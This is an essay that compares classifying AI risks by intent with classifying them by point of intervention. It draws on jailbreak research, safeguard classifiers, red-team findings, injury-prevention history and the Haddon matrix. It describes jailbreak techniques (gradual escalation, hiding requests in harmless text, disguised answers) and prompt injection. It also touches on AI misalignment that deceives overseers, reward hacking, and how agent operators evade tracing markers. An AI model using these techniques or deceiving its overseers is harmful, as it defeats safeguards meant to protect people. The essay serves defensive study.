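# Classifying AI risks by who intends harm or by where to intervene

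## How AI safety research set misuse aside in 2016 and later took it up

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence usually begin by classifying them in one of two main ways. Sorting by intent groups risks by whether a user, an outsider, the AI system or nobody wants the harm. Sorting by point of intervention groups them by where a safeguard could stop or reduce the harm. A safeguard is any measure that lowers a risk, from a training method to a law.

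Suppose a pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website. One company built the language model behind it (the developer), the pharmacy runs it (the operator), a customer types the questions (the user), and the customer's family never use it but may be affected by its answers (third parties). A customer with a headache asks for a safe dose of a painkiller, and the chatbot gives a dangerous one. Another customer, who wants to poison a relative, talks the chatbot into naming the same dose. A classification by intent puts the first case under accidents, because nobody wanted the harm, and the second under misuse, which means a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. A classification by point of intervention may well put both in the same category, because either a filter on the chatbot's answers or a pharmacist who checks large orders before they leave the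 shop would stop both.

Some harms have no culprit. If every pharmacy lays off its pharmacists because its competitors have, and overdoses slowly rise across the country, no single pharmacy could have prevented the rise by acting differently. This is usually called structural risk, and the most common classification by intent divides risks into accident, misuse and structural risks.

### The 2016 agenda

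In 2016 six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an influential agenda for technical safety research that covered only accidents. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design of an AI system. They also described it as a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and builds and deploys a system for it that produces harmful and unexpected results. They noted that public discussion often used "AI safety" to mean accidents of this kind.

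Much of the earlier talk about accidents had concerned superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought such scenarios led to needless speculation, and they wanted problems on which people could run experiments straight away. They picked five, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Negative side effects: a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across the room will knock over a vase in its path, because nothing in its objective mentions vases.
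- Reward hacking: a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess may simply disable its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the designer can tell good behaviour from bad but cannot afford to check often, so the robot has to learn from rare checks that it may bin a stray sweet wrapper and must keep a stray phone.
- Safe exploration: a robot that learns by trial and error should try out ways of mopping, and should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
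- Distributional shift: habits from one setting misfire in another, as when the robot brings harsh factory cleaning materials into an office.

Amodei and colleagues grouped the five problems by "where in the process things went wrong". In the first two, the designer wrote down the wrong objective. In the oversight problem, the designer has the right objective, or a way of judging results against it, but consulting it takes too many resources. In the last two, the objective is right but the learning goes wrong. The agenda therefore used intent to include accidents and exclude misuse, but not to sort the accidents themselves. Sorting by where a fault enters is similar to sorting by where to intervene, but the two can give different answers. The place where a fault enters is often the place to repair it, but a monitor at the end of the process can also catch the effects of a bad objective.

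"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions misuse only near the end, in a short list of related problems with one line on each: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Security concerns what a malicious adversary can do to a machine learning system, and abuse concerns how to prevent people from using such systems to attack or harm others. Because the two are easy to confuse, a footnote distinguishes them. Security covers attacks against a legitimate system, such as a criminal fooling a face recognition system, while abuse covers attacks by a system that the adversary controls, such as a criminal training a "smart hacker" system to break into a website. Amodei and colleagues called research on all six topics urgent and promising. Setting misuse aside was a division of labour that was reasonable on its face, whatever effect it later had on the direction of research.

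Two of the agenda's working assumptions, both out of date within seven years, help to explain why the division looked natural. The first, in the hacking example, is that the criminal trains his own system, so there is no separate developer who could install a safeguard. The second is that systems which only give recommendations to human users typically have limited potential to cause harm, as Amodei and colleagues wrote. They worried more about machines with direct control over things like industrial processes.

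### Chat models, jailbreaks and refusal training

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and other developers soon had chat models of their own. People who wanted to misuse AI no longer had to train a system themselves, because they could use a powerful one that a company provided. The company could try to prevent misuse by training the system, filtering it and monitoring its traffic, so misuse became a problem that machine learning engineers could work on. Text alone had also become a concern, and by 2023 both OpenAI and Anthropic (an AI company that Amodei and Olah had since helped to found) were warning that language models might give non-experts dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

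The basic defence was refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Users quickly found jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. An early one, "Do Anything Now", was in circulation by 2023. In 2024 Microsoft researchers described another, Crescendo, which begins with harmless questions and gradually escalates. Microsoft said it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Kumari, in *Explained*, a primer for the newspaper Business Standard, traces the weakness to a gap between two goals that developers set for a model, following instructions and refusing harmful ones. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request as an instruction to follow.

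Prompt injection is closely related to jailbreaking. An outsider hides instructions in content, such as a web page or an email, that a model reads while working for an innocent user. Writers do not always distinguish the two, and some use "prompt injection" for tricks that users play on a model themselves. A classification by intent has to separate them, because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim of a prompt injection.

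### Classifiers on top of refusal training

In January 2025 Anthropic added a second layer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes separate models that screen a chat model's inputs and outputs. The researchers start with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content, which allows explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes sample questions and answers of both kinds, and other programs translate them, paraphrase them and put them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers train two classifiers on this material. The input classifier screens the user's message. After each token (a word or a piece of one) of the answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the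 system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues targeted the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on the great majority of harmful questions in a field, because a novice trying to make a weapon needs many correct and detailed answers in a row and cannot tell a wrong one from a right one. If an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, roughly the rate of the best attacker in their trial, the chance of getting all the detail for a ten-step process is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent. This calculation is only illustrative, since it treats the steps as independent and equally hard.

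To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that drew answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Much of the partial success came from exploiting the grading system with long, rambling answers that earned points for their length.

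The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any company to deploy it. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a second version with a much longer list of permitted content, this time to guard against chemical weapons. Automated attacks succeeded against it less than 5 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent with refusal training alone. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and running costs rose by 23.7 percent. But no single version was shown to be both deployable and resistant to attacks by people, because the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype and the second version faced only automated attacks.

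A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which starts from the ways attackers had beaten the first design. Some scattered a harmful request through harmless material so that the input classifier missed it. Others had the model disguise its answer, which worked because the output classifier never saw the question. Disguising the answer also made the model perform worse. Two attacks of this sort cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent in one case and 49 percent in the other. The difference between the two suggested to the researchers that attackers could find tricks that reduce performance less.

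The main repair was a classifier that judges question and answer together. To reduce computation, a simple probe first screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones (about 5.5 percent) to the larger classifier. The probe is a small calculation on the chat model's own internal activity. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of requests. Attackers then spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, but nothing that worked on all eight.

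An intermediate version had yielded five such weaknesses in 569,000 attempts, but comparing one find with five gives only weak evidence that the newer version is better. Cunningham and colleagues also admit in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The number of weaknesses a bounty programme finds depends a good deal on who takes part.

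### Outside testers

Governments and nonprofits now run their own attacks on AI models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023, partly by posing as an attacker with the developer's cooperation. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes findings up to late 2025, including that the testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried.

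The effort needed to get past a model's safeguards had risen steeply, though. For one of two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known trick to get answers to biological misuse requests. For the other, the same job took more than 7 hours and a jailbreak that nobody had used before. Progress outside biology was much slower. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remained very hard to defend, because users can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any filter. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness across the models in one public attack competition (R² = 0.097), and the institute attributed the strength of safeguards mostly to how much work a developer had put into them.

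Attackers have kept pace with safeguards. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its testers later took six hours to find a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

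A milder test gave better results for some companies. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), none of the attacks was a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while 448 were on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding a universal jailbreak cost roughly $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI calls its test a floor. The test recombines known techniques, while the British testers invent new ones, so the two sets of results do not conflict. The tests also define "universal" differently. FAR.AI applies the word to any attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. By that standard, the single weakness that Cunningham and colleagues found,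 and did not call universal, might have qualified.

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it had no other way to comply. The order gave no details, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the company said it understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. It added that government, private and internal testers had attacked the model for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, researchers at Amazon had found the technique and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Weaker models turned out to be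 able to do the same.

In 2016, misuse had taken up one line in a list. At the start of July 2026, Fable 5 came back with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that it blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. That figure covers only the one technique, and the new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did. Anthropic conceded that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model.

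### Misuse and accident at once

When the customer in the earlier example talks the pharmacy's chatbot into helping poison a relative, the customer's intent clearly makes this misuse. But the case also fits the 2016 description of an accident. The designer meant the chatbot to help customers and refuse dangerous requests, and it did something harmful that the designer did not want.

Jailbreaking even fits one of the five problems, distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues warned that safety checks which depend on trained models may fail silently when the input differs enough from the training data. That is a fair description of what happens when a strangely worded request gets past a classifier. Jailbreaking also involves both security and abuse, which the footnote was meant to separate, because the user attacks a legitimate system in order to use it against someone else.

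At least some jailbreaks are accidents in the full sense of the 2016 description, which refers to unexpected results and poor design. Jailbreaks still seem to count as unexpected even though every developer now expects them in general, because the next one still comes as a surprise. A railway likewise expects some signal failures and still calls the resulting collision an accident. Poor design is harder to establish. If no model can be fully robust, a successful jailbreak does not by itself show that the model was badly designed. That seems right when a well-defended model fails after seven hours of expert work. It is much harder to say of a model that can be jailbroken for $58 with publicly known tricks, when two competitors withstood the same attacks.

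The word "unintended" causes confusion because it doesn't specify whose intent matters. Amodei and colleagues meant the designer's intent, while a definition of misuse refers to the user's. The difference didn't matter in their example of a cleaning robot, because nobody wanted the vase broken. It matters in a jailbreak, where the user and the designer want opposite things, and in a prompt injection, where a malicious outsider intends harm that neither the user nor the designer wants.

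Sorting by point of intervention avoids this difficulty, because a filter that stops the dangerous dose stops it for both the poisoner and the customer with a headache. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could also rewrite the constitution to deal with misaligned models, where the harmful aim would come from the AI system and there need not be a human culprit. But sorting this way does not put every jailbreak in a single category either, because a successful one has got past the refusal training, the input classifier and the output classifier, any of which could have stopped it.

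## The case for sorting by who intends harm

Sorting by intent would be well worth keeping if people could tell from the intent behind a harm how to prevent it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) defend it on that ground in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that does at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They name four areas of risk, which apply to AI in general and not only to AGI, and a key driver for each.

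| Area | What happens | Key driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user deliberately gets the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A hacker uses a model to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | A model gives answers that convince its overseers although it knows they are wrong |
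| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without knowing that it will | The real world is complex | An agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives, culture and so on | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities |

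Shah and colleagues wanted to group together risks that similar measures could reduce. They therefore sorted risks by abstract features, such as which actor, if any, has bad intent, rather than by subjects such as cyberattacks or loss of control. They treat misuse and misalignment as separate areas because the measures that work against bad human actors differ significantly from those that work against bad AI actors. A developer can try to block a malicious user's access to a model's capabilities, but a misaligned model already has those capabilities, so the developer has to give it different aims or limit and monitor what it does.

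The argument here is that intent is a useful guide to safeguards, not that it is the only correct way to divide up risks. Shah and colleagues call their areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned model might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and they would use measures from both areas against this. Pointing out that a jailbreak can be both misuse and an accident is therefore a weaker objection to their view than showing that the areas don't match up with safeguards.

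Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment stretches the idea of intent quite far. They say a system "knows" the reason for a harmful output if the reason lies in the system or its training and the system could in principle predict it. If a model jokes about death to a user who, unknown to it, is at a funeral, the reason lies outside the system and the harm is a mistake. A loan system that has learned a bias against minority applicants counts as misaligned because the bias is inside it, but it is hardly an adversary, since it doesn't look for ways round the developer's checks. The word "adversary" fits much better in the case that worries Shah and colleagues most, a powerful system that pursues its own long-term goal, knows that people don't want this, and deceives them to achieve it.

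### Noise and enemies

Intent might guide the choice of safeguard because some sources of harm adapt to a safeguard and others don't. An adaptive adversary is an opponent who studies a safeguard and changes tactics to get around it. For example, a user who wants a dangerous answer and gets a refusal can try again in different words. A storm that hits a power line doesn't change in response to the line's protections.

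*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with an example from computer networking. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, along with a checksum, a short number that she calculates from the message. Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives, and if the numbers differ, he knows that noise has corrupted the message. This works well against noise but fails against Eve, who intercepts the message, changes it and calculates a new checksum to match. Against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she calculates from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob have. Eve can change the message but cannot produce the right code for the new version.

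The example makes a good case for sorting by intent because sorting by point of intervention would miss the difference between the two codes. Both do the same job at the same point, when Bob checks the message on arrival, so someone who knew only where the safeguard belonged could easily pick the wrong one.

Alice could avoid the question by always using the stronger code, which also catches noise. Shah and colleagues similarly say that AI defences robust enough for an adversary should also be enough to prevent harm from mistakes. But stronger defences tend to have bigger drawbacks. Anthropic's prototype classifiers resisted attackers well but refused far too many ordinary requests, which is a poor trade-off where nobody is attacking. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) also warn that a developer who thinks only about determined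 attackers may neglect easy measures that would prevent many accidents, even though an attacker could bypass them.

### Random failure and deliberate search

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a safeguard fails on 1 request in 10,000. If each request fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in N requests is

1 − (1 − p)^N

because (1 − p)^N is the probability that all N requests go well. With p at 1 in 10,000, a hundred ordinary requests produce a failure with a probability of about 1 percent. An attacker who makes 50,000 independent attempts gets at least one failure with a probability of about 99.3 percent.

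In practice, some requests are much more likely than others to get past a safeguard. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore give each request its own probability of producing the harmful output. They multiply together the probabilities that each request doesn't produce it and subtract the product from one. When all the requests have the same probability, this reduces to the formula above.

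Neither formula depends on intent. If 50,000 customers with headaches each send one request, the probability of at least one failure is still 99.3 percent. Jones and colleagues set out to solve this problem. Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests and then release it to a public that sends billions a day, so failures too rare to appear in the tests will appear after release. The probability of a failure rises with the number of requests, and innocent people send a popular chatbot many of them.

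People who intend harm can select the phrasings that work. Suppose the average of 1 in 10,000 arises because 1 percent of phrasings get past the safeguard 1 percent of the time, and the rest never do. Someone who picks a new phrasing at random each time needs an average of 10,000 attempts per success, while someone who has found a weak phrasing and keeps using it needs only 100. An attacker can also improve the phrasing or post it online for others to use. Customers with headaches do none of this, and most would not notice that they had found a weakness.

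Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk comes from a small number of unusually effective requests. They had a model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and estimated how likely each request was to succeed. The highest probabilities rose predictably with the number of requests. Using 900 requests, they forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, and 86 percent of these forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones, but an attacker who learns from each refusal breaks that assumption, so the forecasts are probably too low for such an attacker.

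Qi and colleagues put the point more strongly. A failure that happens by accident once in a million times "might be 100% exploited" by an attacker who controls what triggers it. They conclude that the two kinds of risk call for different mathematics. To reduce accidents, a developer chooses the safeguard s that gives the smallest average loss over the requests x that people normally send:

minimise over s: average over x of loss(s, x)

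To resist attackers, the developer chooses the safeguard whose worst case is least bad:

minimise over s: maximum over x of loss(s, x)

The safeguard that works better against accidental harm can work worse against deliberate harm. One filter might fail unpredictably on 1 request in 1,000, while another fails on only 1 in 100,000 but always on the same odd phrase. The second filter is a hundred times better for ordinary customers, but an attacker who knows the phrase gets through it every time, compared with once in a thousand attempts for the first.

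Intent also affects how developers should test a safeguard. The failure rate on a large sample of normal requests predicts future accidents reasonably well, because such faults stay fairly stable once someone has identified them, but it is much less useful for predicting attacks. Shah and colleagues note that a real attacker may put in far more effort than the developer's own testers, so they compensate by giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately weakened version to attack.

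Whether someone intends harm can even affect who should know about a safeguard. Qi and colleagues report that when the United States considered sharing nuclear techniques with other countries, it was often easier to share methods for preventing accidents than methods for keeping out intruders, because sharing security methods could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Published details of a safeguard may well help an intruder get around it, a problem that doesn't arise with hazards such as ice on aircraft.

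All these arguments depend on whether the source of harm adapts, and intent is only a rough sign of that. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area in which casual users attack a system out of curiosity or for fun. A bored student who spends a weekend trying to beat a filter tests it as hard as an equally skilled criminal would, while a would-be poisoner who gives up after one refusal is no harder to stop than anyone else. Still, people who want to cause harm have a reason to keep trying that most other people lack.

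### Tracing a harmful agent to its owner

A recent experiment gives a more concrete idea of how much intent matters. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) studied how to trace an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through tools such as a browser or telephone) to the account behind it. The victim of a harmful agent can see what it does but not who runs it. The company that hosts the model has records of every account, but doesn't know which of its many sessions is doing the harm. This problem arises whether a fraudster built the agent or a careless business misconfigured it.

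Chocron and colleagues propose the same basic solution for both cases. An authorised investigator plants a marker in something the agent will read, such as a message or a web page. The agent passes the marker to its model, and the hosting company searches its records for that short period to find the session and the account. But they regard intent as the factor that most directly shapes the problem, because it determines what kind of marker will work.

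If the operator means no harm, an unusual string of characters, such as a made-up reference code in a message to customer support, is enough for the search to find. In the tests, the search recovered every code planted in a conversation and every code planted in the server responses that a hacking agent read. The main difficulty was that ordinary software sometimes removes a code before it reaches the model. When another language model first extracted the text from web pages, the eight types of visible code that survived best, out of thirty, still reached the model more than 60 percent of the time.

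A malicious operator can defeat such codes by having a program rewrite everything before the model reads it. The investigator then has to use markers that survive rewriting, such as the mood of a caller or the purpose and style of a web page. Each of these markers also appears in many innocent sessions, so the investigator secretly picks a combination from a longer list, and the hosting company looks for sessions that contain most of that combination. The operator may know the list but not which markers the investigator picked, and removing every marker on the list would also remove information the agent needs.

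Chocron and colleagues tested this with five planted properties. A session counted as a match if it showed at least four of them, or at least three for conversations. The table gives the percentage of marked sessions the search found when the operator did nothing, when they rephrased everything, and when they knew the list and rewrote each property on it. The last column gives the percentage of unmarked sessions that matched by mistake.

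| Type of agent | No evasion | Rephrasing | Targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web scraping | 96.9 | 96.2 | 93.9 | 10.6 |
| Conversation | 96.4 | 83.1 | 19.2 | 1.5 |
| Hacking | 96.4 | 92.9 | 71.4 | 3.6 |

Simple rephrasing achieved little, except in conversations. Targeted rewriting hid four out of five conversations, which are short and show each property in only a few places, but it barely affected web pages, which repeat their purpose in headings, menus and text. In separate runs with six planted properties, targeted rewriting also cut the hacking agent's success rate from 39 to 17 percent. An operator who instead discarded everything that looked like it might carry markers would have lost 43 to 84 percent of innocent material, depending on the type of agent.

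The clearest drawback of having to assume malice is false matches. If 10,000 other web-scraping sessions were running during the search period, roughly 1,060 would match by mistake. Requiring all five properties would cut this to about 200, but the search would then find only 86.3 percent of the marked sessions. A long random code has practically no false matches, so using the stronger method on a merely careless business would be wasteful.

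The figures are less reliable than they look because the conversations were synthetic, the false-match rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions, and the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The method also works only if the agent uses a model hosted by a company that keeps records, so a malicious operator can avoid it by running a model on private machines.

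Chocron and colleagues classify cases by the operator's intent alone. They therefore count an agent hijacked by a prompt injection as a case of unintentional harm, even though an outsider wanted the harm. This is reasonable for their purpose, because the operator controls what reaches the model and an innocent operator does not want to remove the markers. The choice of safeguard may therefore depend on the intent of whoever can defeat it, who is not always the person who wanted the harm.

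### An early taxonomy

The idea of sorting AI risks by intent is older than chat models. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, asked how an AI system might come to be dangerous. He named four causes and divided each according to whether the system became dangerous before or after its release:

- On purpose: a programmer sabotages the system during development, or a hacker later reverses a sign in its goal so that a system meant to cure cancer maximises the number of cases.
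- By mistake: the designer gives the system the wrong goal, or the finished system misunderstands a command.
- Environment: a cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware, or people run a program of unknown origin, perhaps one received in a signal from space.
- Independently: the system improves itself and develops goals of its own.

Yampolskiy thought that most work on AI safety concentrated on poor design, and that deliberately malevolent design was the more important problem. He considered AI made malevolent on purpose the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because a person who sets out to build a dangerous system can include every fault that might otherwise arise by accident. He repeated the claim a year later in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016). The argument shows that the worst deliberate system is at least as bad as the worst accidental one, but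 not that deliberate systems cause more harm overall, which also depends on how many people build them and how capable those people are. Amodei and colleagues set misuse aside in 2016, but Yampolskiy's work shows that theirs was not the only view at the time.

His scheme sorts only partly by intent, since it also divides risks by timing, into before and after release. He also admitted that most of the problems could fit in several categories. Researchers at MIT who were building a database of AI risks still took the scheme as the starting point for their own taxonomy of causes in *The AI risk repository* (2024). They chose it because it was highly cited, simple and comprehensive, and defined its categories well enough.

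### Ease of understanding

Sorting by intent is also simple. Nearly everyone learns as a child to distinguish between doing something by accident and doing it on purpose, and a newcomer can apply the distinction to AI without knowing what a classifier or a model's weights are. Grey and Segerie (2025) use a similar division in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook. They sort risks by who or what bears primary responsibility for the harm, which gives them misuse by people, misalignment of AI systems, and systemic risks that arise from complex interactions. They say they chose this division to help explain the risks and identify where to intervene, and they expect most real risks to combine several causes.

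Sorting by intent may also help policymakers. Qi and colleagues describe how academics might call for rules on "AI safety" and mean to include protection against attackers without saying so, while officials from fields such as aviation take "safety" to cover only accidents. The resulting rules could unintentionally leave attackers out. Lin and colleagues expect a clear distinction by intent to help with drafting rules, allocating money and explaining risks to the public. These claims are plausible, but they rest on argument and example, not on tests of whether readers or officials understand one scheme better than another.

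Familiar words can also be misleading. Lin and colleagues themselves apply the phrase "misuse in a safety context" to a case where an innocent user relies on a model's wrong medical advice, though most people would call that an accident. English speakers mark the distinction with "safety" and "security", but Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*), so negotiators who want to separate accidents from attacks have to spell out the difference.

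## The case for sorting by where to intervene

Suppose the manager of the pharmacy learns that its chatbot has told a customer how much of a painkiller would kill someone. She may never find out whether the customer was confused, curious or planning a murder. But she can work out who could have stopped the answer or limited the damage. There are usually several candidates, here ranging from the supplier of the model's training data to the legislators who regulate painkillers.

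| Point of intervention | Who controls it | A safeguard there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data supplier, developer | Remove material about lethal doses |
| Training | Developer | Train the model to refuse dangerous requests |
| Access to the model | Developer | Close the accounts of abusive users |
| Inputs and outputs | Developer, operator | Block dangerous answers with a classifier |
| Tools and permissions | Operator | Let the chatbot answer questions but not place orders |
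| Human checks | Operator | Have a pharmacist review large orders |
| Other businesses | Delivery company | Ask for identification at the door |
| After the harm | Hospital, poison centre | Give an antidote quickly |
| Society at large | Legislators, courts | Limit how many pills a shop may sell at once |

There are three main arguments for sorting risks by where to intervene. One is that a single safeguard often protects against harms with different intents, as the pharmacist's check on large orders does.

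Another advantage of sorting by where to intervene is that every row of the table has somebody who can change something, and whom other people can ask to do so. The label "misuse" points to the customer, who is the person least likely to help prevent it, and "structural" points to nobody in particular.

The remaining argument for sorting by where to intervene is that it doesn't require knowing anyone's intent. A nurse, a novelist and a poisoner can type the same question about lethal doses, and the poisoner has every reason to claim to be a nurse. Intent is even harder to judge in AI systems. Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what the system knew, but an operator who has to decide today what an agent may do can't wait for researchers to determine that.

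People who sort risks by where to intervene can still think that intent matters. They can say that the place to intervene comes first because it determines who has to make the choice, and that this person should then consider intent, among other things. Alice, for example, has to know about Eve, the eavesdropper, before she chooses a code for her message to Bob.

### What injury researchers did about blame

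Injury researchers had a similar argument decades ago. For most of history, people attributed injuries to chance, the clumsiness of "accident-prone" people, or punishment for sin. According to the encyclopedia entry *Injury and Injury Control*, these ideas substantially delayed a scientific approach to prevention. Treating injuries as bad luck or the victim's fault makes it easy to think that nobody can prevent them, or that only the victim can.

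William Haddon rejected both ways of thinking in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980). Haddon was a physician who headed the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. He argued that injuries follow clear patterns of time, place and person, and complained that most earlier researchers had focused almost exclusively on "the initiating shortcomings of the people involved".

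Haddon wanted to classify injuries by what they need in order to occur, as medicine had done with infections. Doctors once named diseases after their symptoms, as with "three-day fever", and later regrouped many of them by the organism each one requires. In 1949 the epidemiologist John Gordon suggested that the equivalent for injuries was an object such as a loose board or a glass-panelled door. Haddon replied that injuries also occur without such objects, but that they do require a transfer of energy to the body, which may be mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. The psychologist James Gibson had recognised this in 1961, and Haddon independently reached much the same conclusion three months later. Haddon added a few special cases, such as drowning, where water interferes with the body's use of energy, and frostbite, where heat is missing.

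Thinking about energy opened up many more places to intervene. A moving car carries mechanical energy much as a mosquito carries malaria, so an engineer can make the car safer without changing how people drive. In 1942, Hugh De Haven studied how people survived falls of 50 to 150 feet and showed that the body can withstand surprisingly large forces for a very short time. Haddon concluded from this that a substantial majority of the people who died in car crashes would have survived in better-designed cars. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (1974) similarly criticizes the old idea of "accident prevention" for ignoring the many ways to reduce injuries even when nobody can prevent the collision.

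Haddon arranged the possibilities in a grid now called the Haddon matrix. Its rows are the periods before, during and after the event. Its columns are the person at risk, the agent (the energy and whatever carries it) and the environment, which *Applying the Haddon Matrix to Frontline Care Preparedness and Response* splits into physical and social. The table below applies the matrix to car crashes. Most of the examples in the first two rows come from *A life course approach to injury prevention*, and the rest are familiar ones.

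| | Person | Car | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Driving experience, sensible speed | Good brakes, a visible car | Speed limits, gradual licensing of new drivers |
| During the crash | Wearing a seat belt | Seat belts, airbags | Crash barriers |
| After the crash | Knowing first aid | A fuel tank that doesn't leak | Fast ambulances, good hospitals |

The matrix doesn't depend on why the car crashed. A seat belt can protect the people in the other car whether the driver was drunk, had a heart attack or rammed them on purpose. Planners have also used the matrix for purely deliberate harm. *The Application of the Haddon Matrix to Public Health Readiness* applies it to a "dirty bomb", an explosive that scatters radioactive material.

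The approach seems to have saved many lives. Travelwest's *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon’s Matrix, and Road Safety*, a briefing from a British transport body, cites an estimate that American vehicle standards based on Haddon's ideas saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002, or about 7,600 a year. The estimate is of lives saved by the standards, some of which might have been adopted however researchers classified injuries.

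Regulators could also order a fairly small number of carmakers to fit seat belts, which probably helped. Safety at home depended much more on persuading millions of families to fix their own stairs. Accidents outside traffic killed 61,544 Americans in 1941 and 59,058 in 1971. The population grew by more than half between those years, so the risk to each person fell, but having an identifiable owner probably helps most where there are few owners and someone can give them orders.

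AI researchers can borrow Haddon's grid more easily than the theory behind it. Haddon could list a handful of agents that cover practically every injury, but a poisoning, a fraud and a wave of layoffs share no such agent. Energy also doesn't adapt to safeguards, as an adversary can.

### Why injury statistics still record intent

Injury researchers have continued to record intent. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, publishes tables of injury deaths with mechanisms in the rows (such as falls, drowning, firearms and poisoning) and intent in the columns (unintentional, suicide, homicide, undetermined, and legal intervention or war). A coroner may know that a man drowned without knowing whether he slipped, jumped or was pushed. His death is still counted as a drowning, with the intent listed as undetermined.

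The tables include intent because it affects which safeguards work against a given mechanism. A childproof cap keeps a toddler out of a bottle of painkillers but hardly slows down an adult who wants to die. A crisis line might help the adult. To decide which of these safeguards to fund, a health department needs separate counts of accidental and intentional poisonings.

### Starting from the harm

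AI policy has concentrated heavily on the model. Developers and government institutes test what it can do, filter its inputs and outputs, and guard its weights. But making one component safer doesn't always do much to reduce harm to people. After Hurricane Katrina killed nearly 1,400 people, the United States responded to the failure of the levees in New Orleans with a $14.5 billion flood control system. That system doesn't fix the weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure that also contributed to the disaster.

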